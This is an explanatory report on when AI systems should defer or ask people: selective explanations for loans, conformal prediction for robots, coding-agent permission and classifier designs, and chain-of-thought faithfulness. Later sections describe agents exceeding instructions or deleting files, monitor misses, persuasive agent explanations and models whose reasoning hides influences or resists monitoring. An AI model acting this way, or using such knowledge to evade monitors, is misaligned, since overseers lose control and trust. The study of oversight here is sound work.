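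Suppose officers judged 200 old loans without seeing the explanations and were right on 140, or 70%. They expected 100 of the borrowers to repay, and 70 did. Where the explanation mainly cited income, 55 of 60 repaid, but where it mainly cited time in the job, only 15 of 40 did. Someone who knew this would reverse the officers' judgement on those 40 loans and be right on 80 of the 100 instead of 70. If the explanations made no difference on the other 100 loans, overall accuracy would rise from 70% to 75%, so the explanations contain useful information that the officers had not used.

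Guo and colleagues applied the method to the book and beer reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiments. The adaptive explanations contained almost no information beyond what was already in people's own judgements. They also barely changed measured accuracy, which was one point higher on books (95% interval 0 to 2) and one point lower on beer (−2 to 0). Guo and colleagues conclude that the method would have predicted this disappointing result.

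They made that prediction after the result was known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast. The second step can also miss a benefit, because an explanation with no new information may still help people notice what is in the file. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Guo and colleagues also re-analysed, highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

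The method still takes little effort to use for rejecting unpromising explanations, since it needs only a pilot study that doesn't show them. It can't identify explanations that will mislead people, because it assumes a rational reader, who never does worse with more information. Giacchetta and colleagues' measure can be negative because it uses real people's decisions.

### Asking for an answer first

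Designers can also change when people see advice. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to answer first or to wait for the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

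If an initial answer makes a €20 loan review take a fifth longer, it adds €4 to the cost. To break even, it has to prevent as many errors as a €4 explanation would need to.

People may also stick with their first answer. In another part of the April 2026 study, 27 students solved visual puzzles, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the two differed, students adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had reported the lowest confidence in their own, but only 36% of the time if they had reported the highest. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, still below the roughly 76% that the interface had reported for the AI. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first on the same puzzles, so it can't show whether committing to an answer made students less willing to adopt the AI's.

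An interface can limit these costs by asking for an initial answer only when the person is likely to do better than the AI, as one of Ma and colleagues' designs did. It can also use the initial answer to choose what to show next. Giacchetta and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Noti and Chen asked people to estimate the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. The software showed an algorithm's risk score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's estimate. People made better final predictions this way than when the software always showed the score.

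### Letting people ask for an explanation

An interface can also show a short answer first and let the person choose whether to see more detail. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) propose that software offer different explanations for different kinds of uncertainty. Their participants used diagrams in which arrows linked causes to effects, such as the effects of fertiliser on a rice crop.

A reader who is unsure whether a larger leaf area makes rice more or less likely to fall over would get a short, searchable statement. A reader who doesn't understand why the two are connected would get a story about a farmer's field. If fertiliser raises the yield in one way and lowers it in another, the reader could hold the other variables fixed or look at a trend line. The software could treat repeated viewing or hovering as a sign of uncertainty, but the reader would decide whether to open the explanation.

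Deng and colleagues based the proposal on two studies. In an experiment, 240 people answered six questions about such diagrams using either direct text or a story with the same facts. Average accuracy was 87.9% with direct text and 91.5% with the story, but in the main analysis this difference could have been due to chance. The clearest gain, about nine points, came on questions about how holding an intermediate step fixed changes the effect being measured.

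In the second study, 24 other people could switch freely between the diagram and both texts. Twenty said they switched because something specific was unclear, and 22 complained about length, repetition or terminology. When interviewers asked about an ideal design, 21 preferred layered, on-demand or changing explanations.

The two studies give reasonable support for offering several explanations, but neither tested software that chose between them. The four propositions Deng and colleagues derive, including the one about matching explanations to uncertainty, still need testing.

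Surprise may be a simpler signal of when to show an explanation. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a household robot that did unexpected things. The odds of wanting an explanation rose by a factor of 3.3 with each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale. Participants preferred a brief account of the circumstances behind the action to a long list of the robot's beliefs.

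When explanations appear only on request, an officer who agrees with a wrong proposal has no reason to ask for one, because she isn't surprised or uncertain. The participants who requested advice from Giacchetta and colleagues' system had a similar problem. With the lower limit on emails, 31% of their requests were for emails on which the policy would have shown advice, barely more than the 25% expected from choosing at random.

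### Whether withholding advice manipulates the reviewer

Ma and colleagues write that they "leverage" cognitive biases. When the AI is more likely to be right, their interface uses anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. An officer could object that her employer is steering her judgement in a way she can't notice or resist. Withholding advice may also clash with the law. Europe's data protection authorities expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, which they can't do if they never see it.

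One reply is that no display is neutral. Showing people advice on every email lowered their accuracy from 79% to 76%, so an employer who always shows it also influences decisions, and for the worse. This is a reason to choose carefully what to show, but not to hide the choice. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that secrecy isn't necessary, because openly displaying both estimates also led to more appropriate reliance.

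When the policy withheld advice, Giacchetta and colleagues told participants that the AI system had determined that assistance "is not required". This isn't always accurate, because the policy also withholds advice that would probably mislead people, and useful advice when other cases need the budget more. An officer told that a difficult file needs no assistance may assume it is easy. A more accurate message would give the actual reason, although researchers would have to test how people respond to it.

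Delaying the system's output raises fewer objections than hiding it. The officer could record an initial judgement, then open the output before making her final decision. This probably answers the Article 14 objection, because she would have all the information in time to use it. However, some of the benefit would disappear if she opened misleading advice every time.

The bank should also record what the officer saw, because a refused applicant who asks about the AI's role in the decision should get a different answer if the officer read the AI's proposal than if the software hid it.

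## Computing a costlier explanation only where it is needed

Computing a good explanation of an AI decision can take thousands of times as much computation as the decision itself. A company can avoid most of that computation by giving every case a quick explanation and computing a better one only where the quick one is probably wrong.

### Why an accurate attribution is expensive

Many feature attributions use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The SHAP method applies it to a model's inputs. The software starts from a typical applicant, adds the real applicant's facts one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. A fact's effect depends on the order in which the facts are added, so the Shapley value averages that effect over every possible order.

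Suppose the applicant's debts lower her score by 35 points if the software adds them first, but by 45 if it has already added her short time in the job. If her other facts don't affect these amounts, the Shapley value of her debts is −40, the figure in the third refusal letter. Her time in the job lowers the score by 10 points if it comes first and by 20 after the debts, so its value is −15.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of included and missing inputs. With d inputs, that takes 2^d runs of the model, which is 16 for four inputs and 1,048,576 for 20. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an exception for models built from decision trees. An algorithm called TreeSHAP avoids going through all the combinations, so a bank with such a model may not need to limit how many explanations it computes.

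Neural networks have no such general shortcut. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, approximated Shapley values for a language model that classified Yelp reviews, running the model more than 8,000 times per explanation. Explaining the dataset's 4,000 reviews took 20 hours on a powerful graphics processor, or about 18 seconds per review.

### Sampling and trained explainers

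With sampling, the software draws m of the possible orders at random, adds the inputs in each order and averages the change each input makes. For d inputs, this takes md + 1 runs, one for the typical applicant and one for each input added in each order.

Newer methods use runs more efficiently. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses a method that fits a simpler model to the sampled outputs, calculates Shapley values from it, and then corrects for that model's errors. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) stops sampling a case once the estimate has settled. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses earlier runs to choose the next one when searching for the text that a language model's answer is based on. With 40 runs, the text it ranked highest was one of the dataset's supporting facts in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for SHAP.

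The other way to reduce computation is to train a second model, called an explainer, to predict the attributions. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) introduced an explainer that estimates all the Shapley values in a single pass. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) then showed that an explainer can learn from rough sampled attributions. Random errors in the samples tend to cancel out over many training cases, but the explainer learns any systematic error. On photographs, the paper's explainer was about as accurate as sampling with 10,000 to 40,000 runs, although the attributions it was trained on had used roughly a tenth as many.

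A trained explainer can do well on average and still mislead people about a particular case. In one example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the language model classified a lukewarm pizza review as negative. The near-exact attribution gave weight to the words "not amazing", but the trained explainer missed them. Someone who saw only the trained explainer's output could not tell that anything was missing.

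### How Selective Explanations combines the two

The trained explainer first produces an attribution for every case. The software then uses one of two measures of uncertainty to estimate how far that attribution is likely to be from the near-exact one.

To measure *deep uncertainty*, engineers train the explainer several times from different random starting points. If 20 versions all score the applicant's debts between −38 and −42, they largely agree, but if their scores range from −10 to −70, the explanation she gets depends heavily on chance. The software calculates the variance of the 20 scores for each input, then averages these variances.

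*Learned uncertainty* requires only one additional model. Engineers train it on past cases to predict the squared difference between the trained explainer's attributions and sampled ones. Because the sampled attributions also contain random errors, the model may partly learn where sampling is unreliable.

The company then chooses the coverage, here the share of cases that keep the explanation that takes less compute. Engineers sort a separate set of past cases by uncertainty and set the threshold so that this share of them falls at or below it. With 1,000 past cases and 80% coverage, the threshold is the 800th-lowest uncertainty.

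A new case above the threshold gets a sampled attribution as well, and the software blends the two. If T is the trained explainer's attribution and S the sampled one, the result is

λT + (1 − λ)S

The weight λ depends on how uncertain the case is. Engineers group past cases into bands of similar uncertainty and draw a second sampled attribution, S′, for each case. In each band, they choose the λ that brings the blend closest to S′:

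λ = Σ (S − S′)·(S − T) / Σ ‖S − T‖²

The sums run over the past cases in the band. If the two samples nearly agree, sampling is reliable, so λ is close to zero and the blend is close to S. If they differ widely, λ is larger and T gets more weight. For example, if T scores the debts at −30, S scores them at −44 and λ is 0.25, the blended score is −40.5.

### Results on text and tables

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets and two language models. One tabular task used 12 inputs to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, and the other used 58 inputs to predict whether a news article would be widely shared. The language models classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative and statements as toxic or harmless.

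The first two columns of figures show how well each measure ranked the trained explainer's attributions by their actual error, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The last two show the average squared error of those attributions.

| Dataset | Deep uncertainty | Learned uncertainty | Error, all cases | Error, least uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.014 | Below 0.003 |
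| News articles | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.032 | Below 0.025 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.11 | Below 0.07 |
| Toxic statements | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.032 | Below 0.007 |

Learned uncertainty was better on three of the datasets and takes less computation, but it was weak on the news articles. A company should therefore compare both measures on its own cases before choosing one.

The method improved the worst explanations most. On the Yelp reviews, escalating 20% of cases reduced the error of the worst 5% of explanations by about 30%, and the reduction was larger on the tabular data. On the toxic statements, the method did better with about 1,000 runs per explanation than sampling alone with about 6,000.

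Blending matters because the explanation that takes more computation isn't always better. The sampled attributions had larger errors than the trained explainer's on the news articles and toxic statements, so replacing the trained explainer's attributions with sampled ones made the explanations worse. Blending the two improved them.

A smaller squared error also doesn't guarantee that the most important inputs are ranked first. On the Yelp reviews, Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that escalating 20% of cases raised the rank correlation with the near-exact attributions from 0.2 to just over 0.3, so the rankings still agreed only loosely. This would be a problem for a lender that has to state its principal reasons. The lender could instead train the learned measure to predict ranking errors, because it works with any definition of error.

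### What 1,000 explanations cost

Suppose a model has 20 inputs and the software samples 12 orderings of them. One sampled explanation takes 12 × 20 + 1 = 241 model runs. An escalated case takes 242 runs, counting the trained explainer's single pass as one.

| Method | Runs for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Trained explainer only | 1,000 |
| Selective, 80% coverage | 800 × 1 + 200 × 242 = 49,200 |
| Sampling every case | 241,000 |
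| Exact Shapley values | About 1.05 billion |

A company can also choose its coverage from its computing budget. If a sampled explanation takes n runs and the budget allows an average of N runs per case, the lowest coverage that stays within budget is (n + 1 − N)/n. With a budget of 25 runs per case, that is about 90%.

These figures leave out the preparation. If the company trains the explainer on 2,000 sampled explanations and then samples two more for each of 1,000 past cases to set the weights, the preparation takes 964,000 runs. The selective method saves 191,800 runs per 1,000 cases compared with sampling explanations for all of them, so it takes about 5,000 cases to make up for the preparation. The company has to repeat the preparation if it replaces the model. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) similarly warns that few people outside industry need so many explanations from an unchanged model.

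### Adding the stakes

This method uses more computation to explain a decision only when the trained explainer seems unreliable on that file. The size of the loan doesn't matter, so a €400 loan may get the more intensive explanation while a €200,000 loan keeps the trained explainer's. The system's confidence in the refusal doesn't matter either, because the refusal can be clearly right even when the trained explainer gives the wrong reason for it.

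The following rule, which is only an illustration and not part of *Selective Explanations*, would take the stakes into account. Let u be the chance that the cheap explanation names the wrong main reason, v the same chance for the blended explanation, w the loss if the main reason is wrong, and k the cost of the extra runs. The blended explanation is worth computing when

(u − v)w > k

Suppose the extra runs cost €0.24 and blending lowers the chance of a wrong main reason from 10% to 4%. The blended explanation is then worth computing if w, the cost of a wrong reason, is more than €4. If a wrong reason costs €2 on the small loan and €100 on the large one, only the large loan should get the blended explanation. But if the cheap explanation for the small loan has a 30% chance of being wrong and blending still lowers that to 4%, blending is worth €0.52, so the small loan should get it too.

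To use this rule, the company would have to convert its measure of uncertainty into a probability. It could compute near-exact attributions for some past cases and count how often, at each level of uncertainty, their main reason differed from the one in the quick explanation.

### Using doubt about the prediction

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose a different trigger, the model's uncertainty about its prediction where it had little training data. This signal is available before anyone computes an explanation. If estimating it takes m runs, an explanation takes n, and the software skips a share ν of the explanations, the cost relative to explaining everything is

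m/n + 1 − ν

With m = 50, n = 5,000 and half the explanations skipped, the cost falls to 51%.

To test whether this trigger identifies unstable explanations, they made small random changes to the inputs and checked whether SHAP still ranked the inputs in a similar order. The table shows the share of stable explanations before and after they left out the half with the most uncertain predictions. The first column is calculated from their results.

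| Dataset | All explanations | Remaining half |
|---|---|---|
| Dried beans | About 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | About 88% | 100% |
| Wine quality | About 64% | 73.5% |

The gain was smallest for wine, where the labels come from tasters' subjective scores and the model's uncertainty differed less from case to case.

Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest sending the uncertain cases to an explanation method that needs more computation, but these results give little reason to expect that to help. The model tested consisted of decision trees, for which TreeSHAP computes exact values. The explanations were therefore unstable because the model's behaviour was unstable, and more computation would not have made them more stable.

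Leaving out the explanation altogether is hard to justify when someone has been refused a loan. Applicants unlike those in the training data would lose their explanations most often, and their refusals probably need the most checking. Pesenti and colleagues found a similar skew towards rare cases in deferral. Sending these applicants' files to a person would be safer than issuing unexplained refusals.

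### Rejecting explanations that people find poor

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) designed REX, a system that withholds both the prediction and the explanation when the explanation looks poor, and leaves the case to a person. REX learns from users' ratings and two automatic measures, stability and faithfulness. Faithfulness is whether the inputs that the explanation ranks highly drive the prediction.

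The researchers used a model that predicts whether a football shot will result in a goal. Five people who knew the sport rated each of 1,050 explanations. The researchers then tested how well several signals separated well-rated explanations from poorly rated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. REX scored 0.64, the model's confidence in its prediction 0.46, and the shot's similarity to the training data 0.39.

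The model's uncertainty about a prediction therefore did not indicate whether people would find the explanation poor. This is compatible with Mikriukov and colleagues' results, because an explanation can be stable and still seem wrong to people.

A score of 0.64 is modest, and the researchers had removed explanations on which the raters disagreed, which may have made the task easier. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on five other datasets, but the researchers simulated those ratings, partly from the same faithfulness and stability measures that REX received as inputs.

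An officer may rate an explanation poorly either because it misdescribes the model or because it accurately describes the model's bad reasoning, such as penalising an applicant for her postcode. Passing the file to a person makes sense in both cases, but computing a more accurate attribution helps only in the first.

### Whether greater accuracy helps anyone decide

The main limit of *Selective Explanations* is that Monteiro Paes and colleagues judge an explanation by how close it is to the near-exact attribution. They rely on earlier studies for evidence that such attributions are useful, and their own experiments didn't test whether anyone made better decisions with the improved explanations.

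Shapley values can also be a poor standard. They misrepresent which inputs matter in some models, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* warns that they are sensitive to correlations between inputs. For example, debts and monthly repayments usually rise together. When the software combines an applicant's large debts with a typical applicant's small repayments, it may be scoring a combination that hardly any real applicant has, and that score still affects the explanation.

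Haag's review found that feature attributions improved people's decisions only slightly compared with AI advice alone, so making them more accurate may not help reviewers much. A bank could test this on old files by giving a random half of its officers near-exact attributions and the rest the trained explainer's attributions. If both groups make equally many errors, the extra computing does not improve the officers' decisions. It could still help refused applicants, because someone refused over her debts but told that the main reason was her short time in the job may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

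## When robots and coding agents stop to ask a person

A loan system makes one decision per file, so it has one chance to escalate. A robot or coding agent works through a task in many steps and could stop to ask a person before any of them. An early mistake can spoil every later step if the system stops too rarely, but a person who is asked too often does much of the work herself and may start approving steps without reading them.

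### A robot with two bowls

KnowNo, a robot planner built at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, was an early attempt to make robots ask the right number of questions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence score, and KnowNo discards those below a cut-off. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

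KnowNo sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to make the remaining options include the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the designers accept failure in 20% of tasks and have nine past instructions with known right actions. The model's confidence in the right action was 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. With N past cases and an accepted failure rate ε, the cut-off is the confidence in position

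(N + 1)(1 − ε)

counting from the highest and rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 30%. A new case is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the nine old ones. The right action therefore has an 80% chance of scoring at least as high as the eighth.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 50%, the metal bowl 35% and the other options 5% each, both bowls pass and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 80% and the metal bowl 12%, the robot goes ahead with the plastic one.

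The guarantee holds even when the model is poorly calibrated, because unreliable confidence leads to more requests for help. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased toward some answer letters. Its plans were still correct 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of trials, compared with 67% for the better model.

Nine past cases could easily be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and made the cut-off slightly more cautious, so the promised rate would hold with 99% probability for the cases they had drawn. For tasks with several steps, they scored each past task by the step where the model was least confident in the right action, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

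The table shows two tests with real robots. The simpler rule adds up the model's confidence in each option, starting with the most likely, until the total reaches a chosen level. The researchers tuned this rule to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

| Test and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
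| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | None |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the simpler rule and succeeded about as often. It still asked at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials, partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous.

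In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks, well short of 85%. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot identifies the objects correctly, carries out the action successfully and gets a faithful answer from the person. It also assumes that new tasks come from the same mix as the past ones, so it no longer holds if the robot moves to a very different kitchen.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average success rate. A robot could fail at every instruction of a rare kind and still meet its target. KnowNo also counts all failures equally, so putting a metal bowl in a microwave counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl. The threshold rule would make the robot ask more readily about the microwave.

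### When a coding agent should ask

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Its next action could be almost any command, so it is hard to collect past cases that represent it, and designers mostly use cruder triggers for asking a person.

The crudest rule is for the robot or agent to ask a person before every action that could change something. This doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of risk, but it produces the most requests.

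A designer can instead sort actions by type. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a scheme for the company's coding agent. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files in the project, because the developer can review the changes later in the version history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model, which blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond the user's instructions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

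In Anthropic's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's instructions.

Finally, the agent can ask when it is unsure. This catches ambiguous instructions, which a rule based on type would miss. This approach fails when the agent is confidently wrong. Moghaddam and Alipour report that language models rarely express doubt unprompted and tend to be strongly overconfident when asked how sure they are.

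Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to ask for approval before an action.

The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that its doubts partly reflect how difficult the task is. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude itself also classified the reasons for stopping.

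Developers seem to want coding agents to stop and ask in more than one situation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, in which 65% wanted the agent to check before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### An experiment with three kinds of permission

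*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission designs in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

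| | Every action | Model first | Rules by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the software showed them. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group did so automatically.

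Some of these approvals were probably sensible. One excessive action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people approved even in the group that reviewed everything. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the gap between that group and the model-first group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment is better evidence that people put off decisions than that rules by type make them careless.

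### How people respond to requests

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier engineering post. Because most commands are harmless, careful reviewers would also approve most requests, so the rate doesn't show whether users review carefully or passively. The reversal rate in the Uber cases has the same limitation.

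Anthropic therefore planted errors, much as the Dutch data protection authority suggests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the second model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

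The company used these results to justify replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Fatigue could explain the decline, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, careful reviewers on real projects could triple the 13.6% catch rate and still miss most dangerous commands.

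Under the threshold rule, fatigue makes fewer requests worthwhile. Suppose a dangerous command causes a loss of €1,000, and a request takes €0.20 of the developer's time. If she catches 17% of dangerous commands, asking is worthwhile when the chance that a command is dangerous exceeds about 0.12%. If she catches only 5%, that chance has to exceed 0.4%. Each unnecessary request may therefore reduce the value of later ones.

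Independent studies also suggest that developers approve agents' actions hurriedly, although these studies rely on developers' own reports. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among other developers. Code review doesn't make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

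Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

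Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Watching works well for mistakes that a developer can reverse, but an interruption may come too late if the agent deletes a database.

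By the test of meaningful human involvement, a reflexive click is hardly a review, so an organisation can't count approvals alone as human oversight.

### What an approval request should explain

Many approval requests show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the request gave them too little information. The paper gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

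A better request would describe the action and its effects, and whether the developer can undo it. It would also identify what the agent hasn't been able to establish. For example:

> I propose deleting 214 files (3 GB) from the folder "old-reports" to free disk space, as you asked. Last night's backup contains 190 of them. The other 24 have no backup, so you could not recover them. I have not checked whether anyone still uses these 24.

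A developer can act on this without understanding the command. She might approve the 190 deletions and ask a colleague about the rest.

Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be reversed, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if it can't. This could make the important requests rare enough that people read them. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, which would mean eight strong warnings per 1,000 actions. Claude also made that classification, and an agent may not always know in advance what a command will destroy.

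Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. "Don't delete these 24 files" and "don't free up space by deleting files" call for different next steps.

More text is not necessarily better. In the same survey, 42% of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Giving people something concrete to inspect may work better. Wu and colleagues found that developers who looked at diffs, which show the lines that have changed, were less likely to approve without scrutiny four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands. The survey can't show that the diffs caused the difference, because developers who look at them may simply be more careful.

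### Whether stated reasoning shows what drove an answer

Ordinary software can count files and look for backups, but the reason for an action usually comes from the agent. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer.

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint in the question. In the version *CRoS* (2026) uses, they take questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to that answer, they count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. A model that switches on 100 questions and acknowledges the hint on 40 of them scores 40%.

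In early 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found that models trained to reason at length disclosed such influences significantly more often than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged them 74.8% of the time, which still left about one influenced answer in four without any acknowledgement. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues had put the same model at 39%. *Lie to Me* attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so these percentages are hard to interpret without the details of each test.

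The definition matters because a model's reasoning can mention a hint without showing that the hint influenced the answer. For example, the reasoning might include the user's suggestion of answer C, then support C entirely on its merits. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) labels such reasoning separately from reasoning that uses the hint as a reason.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on eleven models and confirmed this for hints that require a calculation to use. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail* reports that monitoring can fail even in such cases. An agent may not need to write out a calculation to choose between commands, so its stated reason for a command may be among the less reliable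 parts of its reasoning.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes details of ordinary requests to see which changes affect a model's response. It finds cases where the model's written reasoning gives the wrong cause or leaves out an important part of the decision.

Newer models don't necessarily reveal more of their reasoning. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reports that a measure of how far the model can control its written reasoning rose to 60.9%, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result measures how often the model gives false reasons in everyday work. OpenAI concludes that developers need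 ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

### Explanations written by the system under review

A loan officer who reads a feature attribution at least has a calculation that someone else can repeat, but an agent's explanation of its own request comes from the same model whose judgement the reviewer is supposed to check. If the agent has misread an instruction, its fluent explanation will probably contain the same mistake.

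Anthropic gives its second model only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations because they could persuade the second model to allow something dangerous. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the second model did worse on the actions that exceeded instructions.

Human reviewers can't easily work from bare commands, and an agent's account of its doubts may be the only sign that an instruction was ambiguous. A reasonable request would keep that account apart from the facts about the command. Separate software would supply the files affected and the state of the backups, and the agent's reason would appear below, labelled as its own.

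The form of the question also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some users will reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than because it is wrong, but people evidently engage more when the question is about what they want. They are also well placed to answer that question. The person choosing between KnowNo's two bowls knows which one she meant, so she doesn't need a faithful account of the robot's reasoning.
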